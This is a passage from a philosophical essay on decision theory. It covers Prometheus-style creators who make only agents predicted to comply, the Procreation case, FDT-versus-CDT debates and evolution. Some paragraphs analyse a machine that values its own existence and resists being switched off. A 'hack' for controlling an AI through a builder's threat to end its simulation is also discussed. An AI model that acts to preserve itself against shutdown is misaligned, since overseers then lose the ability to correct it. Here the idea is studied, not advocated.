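Once the machine exists, keeping everything is better by 10 in both rows. The recommendation before it exists changes because a policy of repaying makes the machine more likely to exist. Adding a constant k to every outcome in which it exists increases the value of repaying by 0.60 × k and the value of keeping by only 0.50 × k. The two policies tie when k is 30, and repaying is better when k is higher. If 80 is also added to the outcome in which the machine never exists, repaying is worth 92 and keeping is worth 95, so keeping is better, as it is when k is 0.

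A programmer could make this change without noticing. Suppose a delivery robot has 100 parcels to deliver. She could give it one point for each parcel it delivers, or take away one point for each parcel it fails to deliver. The two scores always differ by 100, so both versions of the robot would make the same deliveries in the same way. But if never existing scores zero, the first version would prefer existing to never existing as long as it expected to deliver something, while the second would prefer never existing unless it expected to deliver everything.

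Treating never existing as terrible is just as substantive a choice. With n at minus 1,000,000, a machine that judged its policies from the standpoint of before it existed would give up 10 units of utility to raise its chance of existing from 50% to 50.1%. If n is minus infinity and every policy leaves some chance that the machine never exists, then every policy has a value of minus infinity, and the machine has no incentive to choose one over another.

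### Valuing only what happens if one exists

One possible response to the problem about zero is to have an agent value only what happens if it exists, an idea that the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong has explored for AI systems. Such an agent could value outcomes in two ways, and only one removes the incentive to bring itself into existence.

An agent's wants might all be conditional on its existence. Broome illustrates conditional wants with someone who wants the sea to be smooth next week if he crosses the Channel, but does not care about the sea if he stays at home. This leaves open whether he wants to cross. In the same way, a machine might be indifferent between all the worlds that lack it, however many paperclips they contain, and still prefer existing to any of them. A designer might give every world without the machine a utility of zero, hoping to make it indifferent to never existing.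 But if the machine's life has a utility above zero, it will prefer to exist.

Alternatively, the agent might judge each policy only by how well things go in the cases where it exists. This is the view from within existence, u(policy), on which a better chance of existing gives it no incentive to repay. The result is the same as if never existing under a policy were exactly as good as existing under it:

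c(policy) × u(policy) + (1 − c(policy)) × u(policy) = u(policy).

No single n could achieve this, because the machine would need an n of 110 when it considered keeping everything and 100 when it considered repaying. The method also has trouble if the builder never makes a mistake, because no machine that kept everything would exist and there would be no cases to average over. The machine would have to work out what it would get if it kept everything and somehow existed anyway.

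This way of valuing policies would not suit every agent. A paperclip maximiser that adopted it would ignore the paperclips that other people make in worlds where the maximiser doesn't exist, so it would no longer be trying to maximise the total number of paperclips.

### Not wanting to die and not minding never having lived

An agent can rank dying and never existing separately because they are different outcomes. Suppose the machine assigns 100 to a long life in which it repays, 110 to a long life in which it keeps everything, 0 to destruction tomorrow, and 100 to never existing. It would give up a lot to avoid destruction. But repaying could not be the better policy when judged from before the machine exists, however accurate the builder was, because existing and repaying would be no better than never existing.

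People's attitudes can have the same pattern. Broome discusses the philosopher Bernard Williams's response to the suggestion that everything a person wants is conditional on being alive. A man who wants a comfortable bed tomorrow, for example, probably wants it only if he will be alive to sleep in it, so this want gives him no reason to avoid dying tonight. Williams replied that many of us also have "categorical" wants, which do not depend on being alive, and that these give us reasons to go on living.

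A categorical want can still depend on the person's having lived. A woman who wants to see her daughter finish school has a reason not to die this year. But if she had never lived, there would have been no daughter, so the same want gives her no reason to prefer having existed. If she instead wants scientists to cure a disease and is close to finding the cure herself, she has a reason both to stay alive and to prefer a world in which she was born, unless someone else would have found the cure just as quickly.

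Someone could even think it bad to have come into existence and still want to go on living. Belshaw (2012) argues that coming into existence is bad for babies, and so was bad for us, but that most of us now have worthwhile lives and ceasing to exist would be bad for us. His claim about babies is controversial, but the two views are consistent. So a builder who sees a machine resist being switched off cannot infer that it would have given up anything to come into existence.

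## A creator who makes only the agents it predicts will comply

*You're in Newcomb's Box* describes a woman who is shown two boxes with $100 in each by Omega, a wise and trustworthy being. She may take both boxes or only box B, so taking only box B costs her $100. She will play only once, and her choice will have no other consequences. Omega then tells her that she was created by Prometheus, a god who was neither omniscient nor especially kind. Prometheus had a large set of blueprints for human embryos. Whenever he guessed that an embryo would grow into a person who would take only box B in this very situation, he created it and implanted it in a human mother; otherwise, he filed the blueprint away. He was the god of foresight, and his guesses were very good, though sometimes wrong.

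Prometheus did not fill the boxes, and each holds $100 regardless of his prediction. His prediction determined only whether he would create the agent who opens them.

### What each theory advises

A follower of CDT takes both boxes. Prometheus made his decision before she was born, so taking the second $100 can't change it. She can admit that his rule favoured people unlike her. Schwarz describes a prisoner and her clone who each do better by confessing, whatever the other does. If they are rational, both confess and serve five years, while two irrational clones who stayed silent would serve one year. If rational people can do worse than irrational people in this case, they can also do worse under a rule about who gets born.

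A follower of EDT also takes both. Doing so is evidence that Prometheus misjudged her, not that she doesn't exist, and she has no stake in whether he predicted correctly. So she compares $200 with $100. When Schwarz taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, he noticed that few who favoured one box used EDT's reasoning. Many agreed, after some discussion, that their reasoning also favoured one box when both boxes are transparent, and they argued from the value of committing oneself. The woman in front of Omega never could commit herself before Prometheus made his prediction.

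A follower of FDT asks what would happen if her decision procedure, given Omega's story, output "both". If Prometheus predicted her choice by working out her reasoning, he would probably have predicted "both" too and left her blueprint in the file. She weighs an extra $100 against a large chance of never having existed, and if she values her existence, she takes one box.

This advice depends on how Prometheus makes his predictions, and he had only an embryo's blueprint to go on. One of HonoreDB's readers pointed out that if Prometheus relied on hard-wired features such as genes, the case would be like the smoking lesion problem. Suppose he had noticed that carriers of a certain gene nearly always leave the second box. He could then be right 99% of the time, and a follower of FDT would still take both boxes, for the same reason that she would smoke in the smoking lesion problem.

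If a follower of UDT has to treat her own existence as an observation, she sets it aside and reasons much as a follower of FDT does. If she may use the fact that she exists, she takes both boxes. One reader who asked whether UDT allowed her to use this "obvious fact" wrote, "I don't even know."

### The calculation

Let p be the chance that Prometheus guesses right, whichever way the person would choose. Let V be the value in dollars that she places on existing, apart from the money in the boxes, and let never existing be worth 0. If her policy is to take one box, Prometheus creates her with probability p, and she then has V + 100. If her policy is to take both, he creates her only by mistake, with probability 1 − p, and she then has V + 200. Judged from before Prometheus decides, taking one box is better when

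p(V + 100) > (1 − p)(V + 200).

For any p above one half, this is the same as

V > (200 − 300p) / (2p − 1).

| Chance that Prometheus guesses right | One box is better if V is above |
|---|---|
| 0.51 | $2,350 |
| 0.60 | $100 |
| 0.67 (two thirds) | $0 |
| 0.90 | −$87.50 |
| 0.99 | about −$99 |

Negative values of V describe someone who would rather never have existed but would accept existence for a little money. If V is −$50 and p is 0.99, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $50, or $49.50, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $150, or $1.50. If Prometheus predicts poorly, the second $100 can make taking both boxes the better policy. With V at $80 and p at 0.6, taking one box is worth $108 and taking both is worth $112.

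Most people would value their lives at far more than this. If V is $1,000,000, taking one box is better when p exceeds about 50.0025%, so even a very slight connection between Prometheus's guess and her reasoning would be enough to make it the better choice.

Once she uses the fact that she exists, p drops out and taking both is better by $100, however much she values her life.

The calculation from the earlier standpoint also assumes that nobody takes her place if Prometheus rejects her. One reader thought that an impartial AI would not care about never having existed, since if it were not alive and happy, presumably someone else would be. Suppose Prometheus would have replaced her with someone who had an equally good life and took one box. An impartial chooser would then value her own absence at V + 100. A policy of taking one box would be worth V + 100 whether Prometheus created her or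 the other person, and a policy of taking both would be worth

(1 − p)(V + 200) + p(V + 100) = V + 100 + 100(1 − p).

Taking both is now better even before Prometheus decides, though by only $1 if p is 0.99. In the original story, he creates every embryo he approves of, so rejecting one does not make room for another.

### Replies from people who take both boxes

The reply that embryos can't think depends on when the test takes place. In the transparent-box case, Omega examines someone who can already reason and who may therefore have made herself into a person who leaves the $1,000. Prometheus examined an embryo, so once a person is able to consider his rule, she can safely take both boxes unless he has some way to punish her.

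In another version of the problem, Omega fills the transparent boxes before the player is born, so she cannot commit to anything beforehand either. A follower of FDT would still leave the $1,000, provided that Omega has forecast how she will reason as an adult. An embryo cannot think and so cannot make a commitment, but FDT requires only that the forecast be accurate.

Another commenter made the point about commitment with Parfit's hitchhiker. In the desert, the commenter would be wise to become someone who pays the driver, and so would pay in the city. But suppose a person appears in the city out of nowhere, and Omega tells him that a driver has just brought him there because she expected him to pay. He is already in town and no longer needs to please her. Everyone Prometheus created is in this second position, because they were never in the desert.

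A second reply is that taking both boxes shows only that Prometheus made a mistake. One reader asked, "How does Prometheus being wrong make me cease to exist?" and another answered that it doesn't. Prometheus expected everyone who hears Omega's speech to take one box, because he created nobody else on purpose. A listener who takes both boxes proves his prediction wrong but doesn't change what he predicted when he created her.

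One reader would take both boxes even if an omniscient Omega had done the selecting. This reader argued that Omega would then be wrong, and that if Omega couldn't be wrong, the problem was paradoxical from the start. But the story is consistent if the listener takes one box, because perfect foresight rules out only a listener who takes both. A more cautious reader suspected that anyone who tried to take both might die of a sudden cardiac arrest before choosing, which would arguably satisfy Prometheus too. That reader decided to take one box rather than "tangle with the gods".

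People who would take both transparent boxes are not troubled by the objection that such reasoning would also justify taking both. One participant who had favored taking both changed sides after reading Yudkowsky's paper on timeless decision theory, reasoning that people who leave the $1,000 find the other box full more often. The participant still doubted that a human could easily leave the $1,000 when it was in plain view.

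Someone who leaves the $1,000 but takes both of Omega's boxes needs to explain why they choose differently in the two cases. One commenter suggested that we could watch many people play Newcomb's game and see who gets rich, whereas we could never observe that people who take both boxes had probably never existed. Another commenter answered that watching other players helps people's intuitions but is not essential to Newcomb's problem. That seems right, because a player who knows how the predictor works can calculate the odds without seeing anyone else play.

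Intuitions are a poor guide here for another reason. *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* uses the name "Parfitian filter" for selection that favours minds able to do something that can no longer benefit them. According to the post, such a mind feels that it should do the act. If Prometheus's rule worked this way, most of the people he created would feel that they ought to leave the second box, whether or not they had a reason to.

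### Self-mutilation against a million dollars

Aris Katsaris, one of the commenters, proposed a much harsher version, in which people choose between horrible self-mutilation and $1,000,000, and Prometheus created only those he expected to choose mutilation. Katsaris would take the money. He wrote that if Prometheus were right 99.99% of the time, there would be 10,000 people who mutilated themselves for every one like him. But he already knows which kind he is. In his view, the relevant probability is the chance that Aris Katsaris would take the money, which is close to 1, not the chance that a typical creation of Prometheus would.

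Suppose that he values his life at $10,000,000, and that mutilation would reduce its value by $9,000,000. Before Prometheus decides, a policy of choosing mutilation is worth 0.9999 × $1,000,000, or $999,900, and a policy of taking the money is worth 0.0001 × $11,000,000, or $1,100. The method that recommended giving up $100 therefore also recommends mutilation, although mutilation leaves an existing person $10,000,000 worse off than taking the money would.

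The same method shows how much a creator could demand. Suppose he wants something that would cost a person D, and offers nothing except the chance of having existed. A policy of complying is better when p(V − D) > (1 − p)V, or

D < V(2p − 1)/p.

If the creator is right 99% of the time, he can demand almost 99% of the value of the agent's life. If he is right 60% of the time, he can demand a third of it, and if he is right 51% of the time, about 4%.

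A defender of the earlier standpoint can point out that a sufficiently horrible demand would make never existing the better outcome. But that limit still allows a creator to take nearly everything that makes a life worth living. Someone who gives up $100 because of this calculation has no obvious reason to refuse larger demands that fall short of it. Katsaris's example is therefore the most damaging objection in the thread, at least for people who are sure they would take the money.

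One reader wondered whether people should refuse for a collective reason, to deter creators from making only the agents they predict will comply. Refusal could deter a creator who wanted the obedience for some purpose and foresaw the refusal when he chose his rule. But Prometheus gains nothing from the box that people leave behind, so it is unclear how refusal would deter him.

### Answers from UDT's defenders

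A defender of taking one box said the disagreement came from two ways of thinking about the choice. One person thinks, "If I take both, Prometheus must have been wrong." Another thinks, "If I take both, Prometheus probably didn't create me." The defender objected that the first person had already relied on the fact that she exists. An opponent replied that she had relied only on Omega's word, and that it was easy to imagine Omega saying something else, such as that Prometheus had selected people who take both. The defender answered that nobody can ever learn of her own non-existence.

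Another defender said that whatever a person has observed is "merely one event among other possibilities", and that she should maximise her expected utility over all of them. An opponent replied that the other possibilities don't exist. Some readers tried to answer this objection by assuming the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which physical processes produce many versions of the world, so that the other possibilities would exist. Then p could be the share of worlds in which Prometheus creates a woman who takes one box. She would take one box if she wanted to exist in more worlds. But one reader did not care about "existing less frequently", and the calculation gives such a person no reason to leave $100 behind.

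The commenter who read UDT as advice to do the best for every copy of oneself that faces the decision was relying on a rule given by cousin_it (2010), in *Another attempt to explain UDT*. The agent assigns a weight to each possible universe and never changes these weights, whatever it observes. It then finds all the copies of itself that face the same decision, and chooses the act that logically implies the greatest weighted sum of utilities. If w is the weight of a universe and U(d) is the utility there if the agent's decision is d, it chooses the d that maximises

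the sum of w × U(d) over all the universes.

On the commenter's reading, the rule favours taking both boxes. But if Prometheus decides whether to create the woman based on what she would do, her choice may matter even in universes where she doesn't exist.

Another reader, Vladimir_M, restated the rule in a way that cousin_it accepted and that helps to settle this. The restatement treats the agent as a procedure that takes an input and returns a choice, and each possible universe as a program that may or may not call the procedure with that input. Changing what the procedure returns for that input can affect only the universes that make that call. The others add the same amount to the sum whatever the agent chooses, so they don't affect the comparison between choices.

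If Prometheus works out what the woman's procedure would return when Omega speaks to her, he runs it himself, even in a universe where he then rejects her. Her choice therefore affects that universe, and under the rule she should take one box if she values existing enough. If he only checks for a gene, the procedure never runs in a universe where he rejects her, so the rule leaves that universe out and she should take both boxes. So the commenter's reading gives the right answer for only one of these two kinds of Prometheus. The rule itself is still open to dispute, and cousin_it had not decided whether to accept UDT.

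### If Prometheus runs a conscious simulation

Prometheus might also have guessed by simulating each person's life up to the meeting with Omega. If the simulations were conscious, a simulated woman would hear the same speech about her creation and could not tell that she was not the woman it described. If she took one box, Prometheus would create a person from her blueprint. If she took both, he would end the simulation and file the blueprint away.

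This changes the answer for a CDT agent, because her choice may now cause the creation. Neal calculates the effect in Newcomb's problem. Suppose a player thinks she is equally likely to be the real participant or the simulation, and wants the real participant to do well in either case. Taking one box loses $1,000 if she is real and gains the real participant $1,000,000 if she is simulated. The expected gain is half of $1,000,000 minus half of $1,000, or $499,500, so a CDT agent should take one box.

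For Prometheus, let q be the chance that the chooser is the simulation, and let W be the value she places on his creating the person. Taking one box loses $100 if she is the created person, and brings about something she values at W if she is the simulation. CDT therefore recommends one box when

q × W > (1 − q) × 100.

If q is one half, W has to be more than $100.

Prometheus creates a person only if the simulation takes one box, whereas in Neal's case the real participant exists whatever the simulation chooses. If the simulation is accurate, someone who takes both boxes is almost certainly simulated, because Prometheus hardly ever creates a person who would take both. So someone who notices she is about to take both boxes has strong evidence that her $200 is simulated and that her choice will decide whether Prometheus creates anyone.

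The value of q is controversial when the predictor is less accurate. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* describes a predictor in Newcomb's problem who tosses a coin. On heads he fills the box at random. On tails he simulates the player correctly, so he is 75% accurate overall. One common way of dividing the player's confidence gives her a one-in-four chance of being the simulation, and another gives her one in three. The fractions would be different in Prometheus's case, because he might never create a second chooser. But even if q were only one in four, W would need to be only slightly more than $300, and many people would value a good human life at far more.

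W could still be zero. Neal assumes that the predictor in Newcomb's problem, who corresponds to Prometheus, ends the simulation soon after the simulated player chooses. A simulated player who didn't care about the real participant would therefore decide as if she were real, and under CDT would take both boxes. Neal finds such indifference bizarre, because the simulated player's thoughts are almost the same as the real participant's and she is never sure that she isn't that participant. He adds that a person changes from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about "me", and not about people very like her, would have no reason to care about her own future.

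Neal's argument is persuasive for Newcomb's problem, where the participant already exists and could use the money. It is less persuasive here because nobody yet exists to receive the benefit. Frick holds that our reasons to benefit people are conditional on their existence. Someone who agrees can care about everyone who exists, including people almost identical to her, and still see no reason for Prometheus to create another person. She would take both boxes even if she were sure that she was the simulation.

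Prometheus also probably could not run such simulations. Neal thinks that a predictor would need very detailed measurements of a participant's brain and a room isolated from the outside world, and that even small errors could change some people's decisions. Prometheus would have to start from an embryo's blueprint and simulate a whole upbringing, along with everyone who took part in it. If he used a cruder method that involved no consciousness, a chooser who knew she was conscious would know that she was not part of his forecast. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* suggests that perhaps she should identify with the prediction anyway, because it matches what she does. But if there is nothing it is like to be a prediction, a match in behaviour gives her little reason to think she might be one.

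### Creating oneself or somebody else

A simulated woman who takes one box may cause Prometheus to create a person, but like any simulated agent, she already exists when she chooses. Prometheus also simulated people whose blueprints he later rejected, so her choice of one box did not cause him to simulate her.

The person he creates begins as an embryo with none of the simulated woman's memories. If the simulation was accurate, the embryo will grow into an adult with matching memories, but she will have acquired them in her own childhood. She is more like a twin born later into an identical life than a continuation of the simulated woman.

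Neal offers a different reason for treating a simulation and a real person as two people. Suppose a predictor in Newcomb's problem runs three simulations of a player and predicts the choice that most of them make, and the player and her simulations can all choose at random. Their best policy is to take one box with a probability of about 99.98%. On average, the real player then gets eight cents more than the $1,000,000 she would get if they always took one box. This gain is possible only because the real player sometimes takes both boxes when most of the simulations take one. Neal concludes that the player and her simulations cannot be a single person who necessarily makes the same choice each time. Someone could still call them one person in several places, but would have to accept that this person can choose differently in each.

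If the simulated woman and the created woman are different people, the simulated woman may have a real incentive to take one box, and even a follower of CDT can recognise it. But it is an incentive to bring someone else into existence. Prometheus has already created the other woman by the time she chooses, so her choice affects only $100. A woman facing the choice may never learn which of the two she is, but she can't bring herself into existence in either case.

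The answer is less clear for an AI. Neal notes that a predictor could copy a program running on an ordinary digital computer, run the copy in the same artificial surroundings, and predict the original's choice perfectly. He leaves open whether the program and its copy would be two conscious beings or one. A builder could also save the state of a simulated machine after it had chosen, and start the finished machine from that state with its memories intact. The finished machine could reasonably be considered the one that chose, but it would have chosen to continue existing rather than to come into existence.

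HonoreDB said in the discussion that the argument suggested "a truly marvelous hack" for creating an AI that wants to fulfil its creators' intentions. If the AI might be a simulation that its builder will keep running only if it complies, the hack relies on an ordinary incentive to survive. Without a simulation, the builder would need an AI that preferred existing to never existing and ignored its knowledge that it already existed. A builder who could choose an AI's values and decision theory that precisely probably wouldn't need the hack to make it want what she intended.

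## Parents, evolution and choices shared with ancestors

Prometheus created people based on forecasts of what they would do. Parents seldom forecast anything so specific, but they do choose whether to have a child, and their children may later face the same choice. If a parent and child reason in the same way, the child's reasoning might have some bearing on whether the parent had the child, even though nobody made a prediction.

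### Schwarz's Procreation case

In Procreation, a case from Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), a man is deciding whether to have children. He is sure that having them would make him miserable. He also has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. He highly values existing, even if he is miserable.

A follower of CDT stays childless because his choice cannot affect his father's. A follower of EDT who takes into account that he exists also stays childless, since he already knows his father had a son. A follower of FDT considers what would be true if FDT recommended staying childless. His father would probably have followed that recommendation, so he would not exist. He therefore has children and is miserable.

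Schwarz, who had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, uses Procreation against their claim that FDT's followers do better. He grants that it can make sense to count the effects of an agent's own dispositions. The predictor in Newcomb's problem responds to the agent it examines, so an engineer building a successful agent would have to consider what the predictor will find. But nobody in Procreation examines the son. Under FDT, he must weigh what would happen if FDT recommended an act to everyone who follows it, including his father, who decided before the son was born. An engineer who designed only the son could give him CDT, and the son would still exist and have a better life.

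Two readers of Schwarz's post thought the case was inconsistent. If the father faced exactly the same choice, he too must have believed that his own father had followed FDT in the same situation, and so on back through the family. But there must have been a first ancestor whose existence did not depend on anyone following FDT. FDT would have given him no reason to make himself miserable, so he would have stayed childless and none of his descendants would exist. Schwarz replied that the son only has reason to believe his father faced the same choice, and could be wrong. This makes the case consistent but weaker, because the more the son doubts that his father faced the same choice, the less reason FDT gives him to have children.

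### Whether the case is fair

Heighn, a LessWrong contributor, answers in *Defending Functional Decision Theory* that FDT and CDT followers face different problems in Procreation. Suppose a life without children is worth $1,000,000 to the man and a life with them $100,000, and that there is a 99% chance that his father did what FDT recommends. An FDT follower values having children at 99% of $100,000, or $99,000, and staying childless at 1% of $1,000,000, or $10,000. A CDT follower assumes that his father had him, compares $100,000 with $1,000,000, and stays childless. He ends up $900,000 better off than an FDT follower who exists. Heighn thinks this is only because Schwarz gave the man an FDT father, which leaves an FDT follower with no better option than having children.

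Heighn adds that a CDT father would reverse the result, since FDT followers would then live happily without children while CDT followers would almost certainly not exist. This argument fails because a father who followed CDT would have stayed childless whatever theory his son would have followed, so both kinds of son would be equally unlikely to exist.

Defenders of FDT need some notion of a fair problem, because a hostile enough environment can make any theory do badly. Schwarz himself imagines someone who gives FDT followers only bad options and CDT followers great ones. According to *Problematic Problems for TDT*, a problem is fair if the reward depends on what the agent chooses and not on how it chooses. (TDT is Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT.) Newcomb's problem is fair by this definition, but a version in which the predictor leaves box B empty whenever it detects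 a TDT agent is not.

The same post describes a case that passes the test but still puts TDT at a disadvantage. The predictor simulates a TDT agent facing the problem and fills box B only if the simulated agent takes one box. A real TDT agent reasons the same way, so it takes one box and gets $1,000,000. An agent that follows a different theory can take both boxes and get $1,001,000. Procreation has the same structure, with the father in place of the simulation. His decision is the same whatever theory his son follows, and two sons who make the same choice get the same result. So Procreation is fair by this test, although only a son who follows FDT will think his choice is linked to his father's.

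Schwarz doubts that any neutral test could settle the dispute. Yudkowsky and Soares call a dilemma fair if, among other things, its outcome depends only on what the agent does or would do in it, but the theories disagree about what depends on what. Followers of CDT can say that even Newcomb's problem is unfair, because their winnings depend partly on the contents of a box that they can't affect.

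In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, omnizoid replies to Heighn that being rational need not benefit the agent. If a demon tortured only very rational people, that would not show that its victims had reasoned badly. Heighn, in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3*, treats "What should I do?" and "What type of agent do I want to be?" as the same question. According to omnizoid, the two questions have different answers whenever an agent has already received the reward for being a certain type. In Procreation, for example, the man already exists, so having children can only make him worse off.

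But omnizoid also argues that CDT is right about Procreation because its followers live better lives in that case. Someone who thinks being rational doesn't always make people better off can't treat those better lives as proof that CDT is rational, just as the winnings of people who take one box don't prove that taking one box is rational. The argument from timing is stronger because it doesn't depend on who ends up better off. Schwarz suggests comparing theories by their results across a wide range of problems, however the agents came to face them. He thinks selfish followers of CDT generally do better by this standard, but admits he can't prove the standard is the right one.

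### A father and son with the same theory

Heighn proposes a variant, Procreation*, in which the father followed the same decision theory as the son. If they follow FDT, both have children, and the son exists but is miserable. If they follow CDT, the father stays childless and the son almost certainly never exists. Heighn concludes that FDT beats CDT.

Whether it does depends on the numbers. Suppose that a happy life without children is worth 10, a miserable life with them is worth 2, and never existing is worth 0. Suppose also that the son is certain to exist if his theory recommends having children. Let q be the chance that he would exist even if it recommended staying childless, perhaps because his father had a child by accident. Judged before he exists, having children has an expected value of 2 and staying childless has an expected value of 10 × q.

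| Chance of existing if the theory recommends staying childless | Value of having children | Value of staying childless | Better policy before existence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 1 | have children |
| 20% | 2 | 2 | tie |
| 30% | 2 | 3 | stay childless |

In the original case, Schwarz says only that there is "a significant probability" that the man would not exist. With these values, under FDT, he should have children only if that probability is above 80%.

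Procreation* also has the problem of the first ancestor. One way to solve it is to imagine a family whose founder enjoyed raising children. He has a son who would not enjoy it, and up to nine more generations of sons could follow, all like the first, before the line ends for some unrelated reason. The sons know this history and follow the same theory, but none knows his place in the line. If their theory recommends having children, all ten exist, each with a life worth 2. If it recommends staying childless, only the first exists, with a life worth 10. A son who sets aside the fact that he exists, and thinks he could equally well be any of the ten, gives himself a 10% chance of existing if the theory recommends staying childless. He therefore prefers that it recommend having children, which gives him an expected value of 2 rather than 1. If there could be only three sons, his chance would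 be one in three and he would prefer that it recommend staying childless.

The sons must not know their places in the line. If the first son knew he was the first, he would know that his father had him for pleasure. FDT would then give him no reason to have children, and the line would end with him.

In the ten-generation family, following FDT leaves the first son 8 worse off, and the other nine exist because of it. An engineer designing the whole family and adding up the value of their lives would get 20 with FDT and 10 with CDT. But if the engineer were designing only one of the sons, and his father had already had him, CDT would be better by 8. A commenter on omnizoid's earlier post *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* suggested that the dispute is largely about preferences, with an "FDT" agent valuing all copies of itself equally and a "CDT" agent valuing only the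 one it finds itself to be. The sons are not copies of one another, but their case supports this reading.

One reader of *Defending Functional Decision Theory* objected that the son in Procreation* already exists, so FDT can be said to win only if he cares about how many branches of reality he exists in. Heighn replied that the son's decision procedure runs first in his father. If it returned "don't have children" there, the son would not exist to ask the question. If we assume he does exist, his father had children, so he will necessarily have them too, and it is "not much of a decision problem anymore".

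This is true only if father and son can't choose differently. In that case the son learns from his own existence what he is going to do, and the prospect of existing gives him no incentive because his choice is no longer open. If they can choose differently, he may know that his father had him and still have two options, worth 10 and 2.

In *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #5*, Heighn says that when a creator predicts an agent by running its decision procedure, the agent's decision also takes place in the creator's head, before the agent exists. In Procreation*, the son's decision would take place in the father's head. But the father already existed when he made his own decision, which was about his own life. Each man in the family can cause only the next one to exist, not himself.

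### Evolution in place of the father

The second half of *You're in Newcomb's Box* extends the idea to evolution, which HonoreDB calls Azathoth, after the mindless god in H. P. Lovecraft's stories. People say that a knife has a handle so that they can hold the knife safely, and that they have eyebrows to keep sweat out of their eyes. Such explanations are shorthand for a process that favours useful designs. Taken literally, they would mean that later uses caused earlier designs.

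HonoreDB argues that anyone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem should take this shorthand more literally. A one-boxer would say box B is full because she is going to leave the other box. By the same reasoning, she exists because she is going to have lots of children. If she values having existed, she should therefore have more children than she otherwise wants, and perhaps cheat or even murder if that would spread her genes. How far she should go depends on how bad she thinks it would be never to have existed. HonoreDB did not want anyone to act on this argument and asked readers to refute it.

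Most of the commenters who discussed the argument rejected it. Several pointed out that evolution doesn't involve predicting how any individual will behave. A person exists because her ancestors reproduced, and nothing in that process depended on whether she would reproduce. A builder, by contrast, selects machines based on how she expects each one to behave.

HonoreDB replied that a predictor doesn't need to model anyone. Suppose Omega finds the past player who most resembles you, and fills box B if that player took one box. Most people who take one box in the original problem would still do so. One commenter pointed out that if you have a 95% chance of making the same choice as the past player, Omega is in effect a predictor that is right 95% of the time. But when the past players are your own parents, you know what they chose, because you wouldn't exist if they hadn't had a child. Box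 B is certain to be full, so you can take both boxes.

Another commenter's example shows a different weakness in the argument. A predictor offers everyone the same game and always fills box B, because it expects everyone to leave box A. Box A contains a white elephant, which most people would pay to avoid, so the predictor is nearly always right. But you value the elephant at $1,000. The predictor's record is no evidence that your own choice affects box B, so you should take both boxes. Similarly, an expectation that people will reproduce is usually correct because most people want children anyway, not because it tracks anyone's reasoning.

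Parents sometimes have expectations about a particular child, and may have had her because of them. One commenter imagined a mother who supports the Boston Celtics and had a child because she was 99.9% certain that the child would support them too. The commenter thought it insane to conclude that a child who hates the Celtics must support them in order to have existed. Such a mother is more like Prometheus than like evolution, but she is probably relying on how children in such families usually turn out, not on how this child will reason.

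### What the ancestors were thinking

The argument also assumes that a person's decision resembles the decisions that led to her birth. Several commenters replied that their ancestors had never heard of the argument and had presumably reasoned causally, if they reasoned at all. One compared this to thinking of a product you would love to buy and finding that nobody sells it because nobody else has had the idea. Another pointed out that people's genes spread mainly through their desire for sex and status, and that birth control played little part. So even an ancestor who reasoned carefully about many things may never have made a decision about having children that could resemble a descendant's.

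Schwarz's account of how evolution could have produced people who cooperate offers a simpler explanation of why people have children. He notes that evolution can change what people want without changing how they make decisions. A CDT follower who cares about others will often cooperate, and similarly one who wants children will have them. Heighn objects that changing an agent's wants does not fix its decision theory, just as a chess program that plays badly needs a better algorithm, not a rule that counts the opening position as a win. Heighn may be right about how to judge decision theories, but people's wants are enough to explain why they have children, without any bargain between them and their ancestors.

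### Genes and the smoking lesion

Parents and children share genes even when they don't reason from the same arguments. HonoreDB pointed out that a person whose parents had no genetic inclination to have children would almost certainly not exist. In reply, one commenter compared the argument to the smoking lesion problem, where smoking is evidence of a cancer it does not cause.

Suppose a gene makes its carriers less inclined to have children. The gene corresponds to the lesion, staying childless corresponds to smoking, and being unlikely to have been born corresponds to cancer. If carriers have a 70% chance of reproducing in each generation and non-carriers have an 80% chance, a line of carriers is only about 26% as likely as a line of non-carriers to continue for ten generations. A woman who decides to stay childless therefore has some evidence that she carries a gene that made her birth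 unlikely. But having children would not remove the gene, just as quitting smoking would not remove the lesion.

HonoreDB claimed that any theory that recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem also requires people to try to maximise their reproduction. This is false if the comparison with the smoking lesion is right, because Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory recommends taking one box but gives the causal answer in Solomon's problem, which is the same type of case as the smoking lesion.

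Another commenter thought the comparison with the smoking lesion failed because the lesion produces only an urge, and a smoker who notices the urge can still decide freely, whereas a gene could influence all of a person's reasoning about children. If she reasoned differently, her ancestors who carried the gene might have done so too. The reply was that those ancestors did reproduce, whatever the gene inclined them to do, so her decision affects only whether she passes the gene on herself. A further commenter argued that someone who sticks to a decision theory has overridden her genetic inclinations, so her choice reveals little about her genes unless some gene inclines people to adopt that theory.

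The philosopher William MacAskill doubts that a sharp line separates a lesion from a predictor. He imagines a physical process, S, that causes both a tendency to take one box and the presence of the money. FDT recommends taking both boxes, because S is not a predictor. He then makes S gradually more complicated, until it closely resembles one. At some point FDT has to change its advice, and MacAskill finds it very implausible that the advice should change there, perhaps because of a tiny physical change.

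In *Defending Functional Decision Theory*, Heighn replies that what matters is whether two systems compute the same function. Two systems do so if they give the same answers to the same questions, even by different steps, as two sorting programs can. In another of MacAskill's examples, someone inspects S before deciding whether to put the money in the box. Heighn says this changes nothing, because neither S nor the person inspecting it computes what the chooser computes. omnizoid answers that anything that reliably indicates the chooser's conclusion should count equally, whether or not it runs the chooser's reasoning.

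This dispute matters for creatures whose genes largely determine their decisions. One commenter in the thread wondered whether an alien like that should accept the evolution argument. On Heighn's account it should not, unless its ancestors also ran the same computation, because genes do not work out whether to have children, whereas a parent can, perhaps in much the same way as the child will later.

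### The dependence that the argument needs

HonoreDB's argument therefore requires more than shared genes. At least one of the person's ancestors must have had a child because of reasoning that the person is now repeating, and must have been likely to stay childless if that reasoning had reached the opposite conclusion. The person must also value having existed and set aside her knowledge that she exists.

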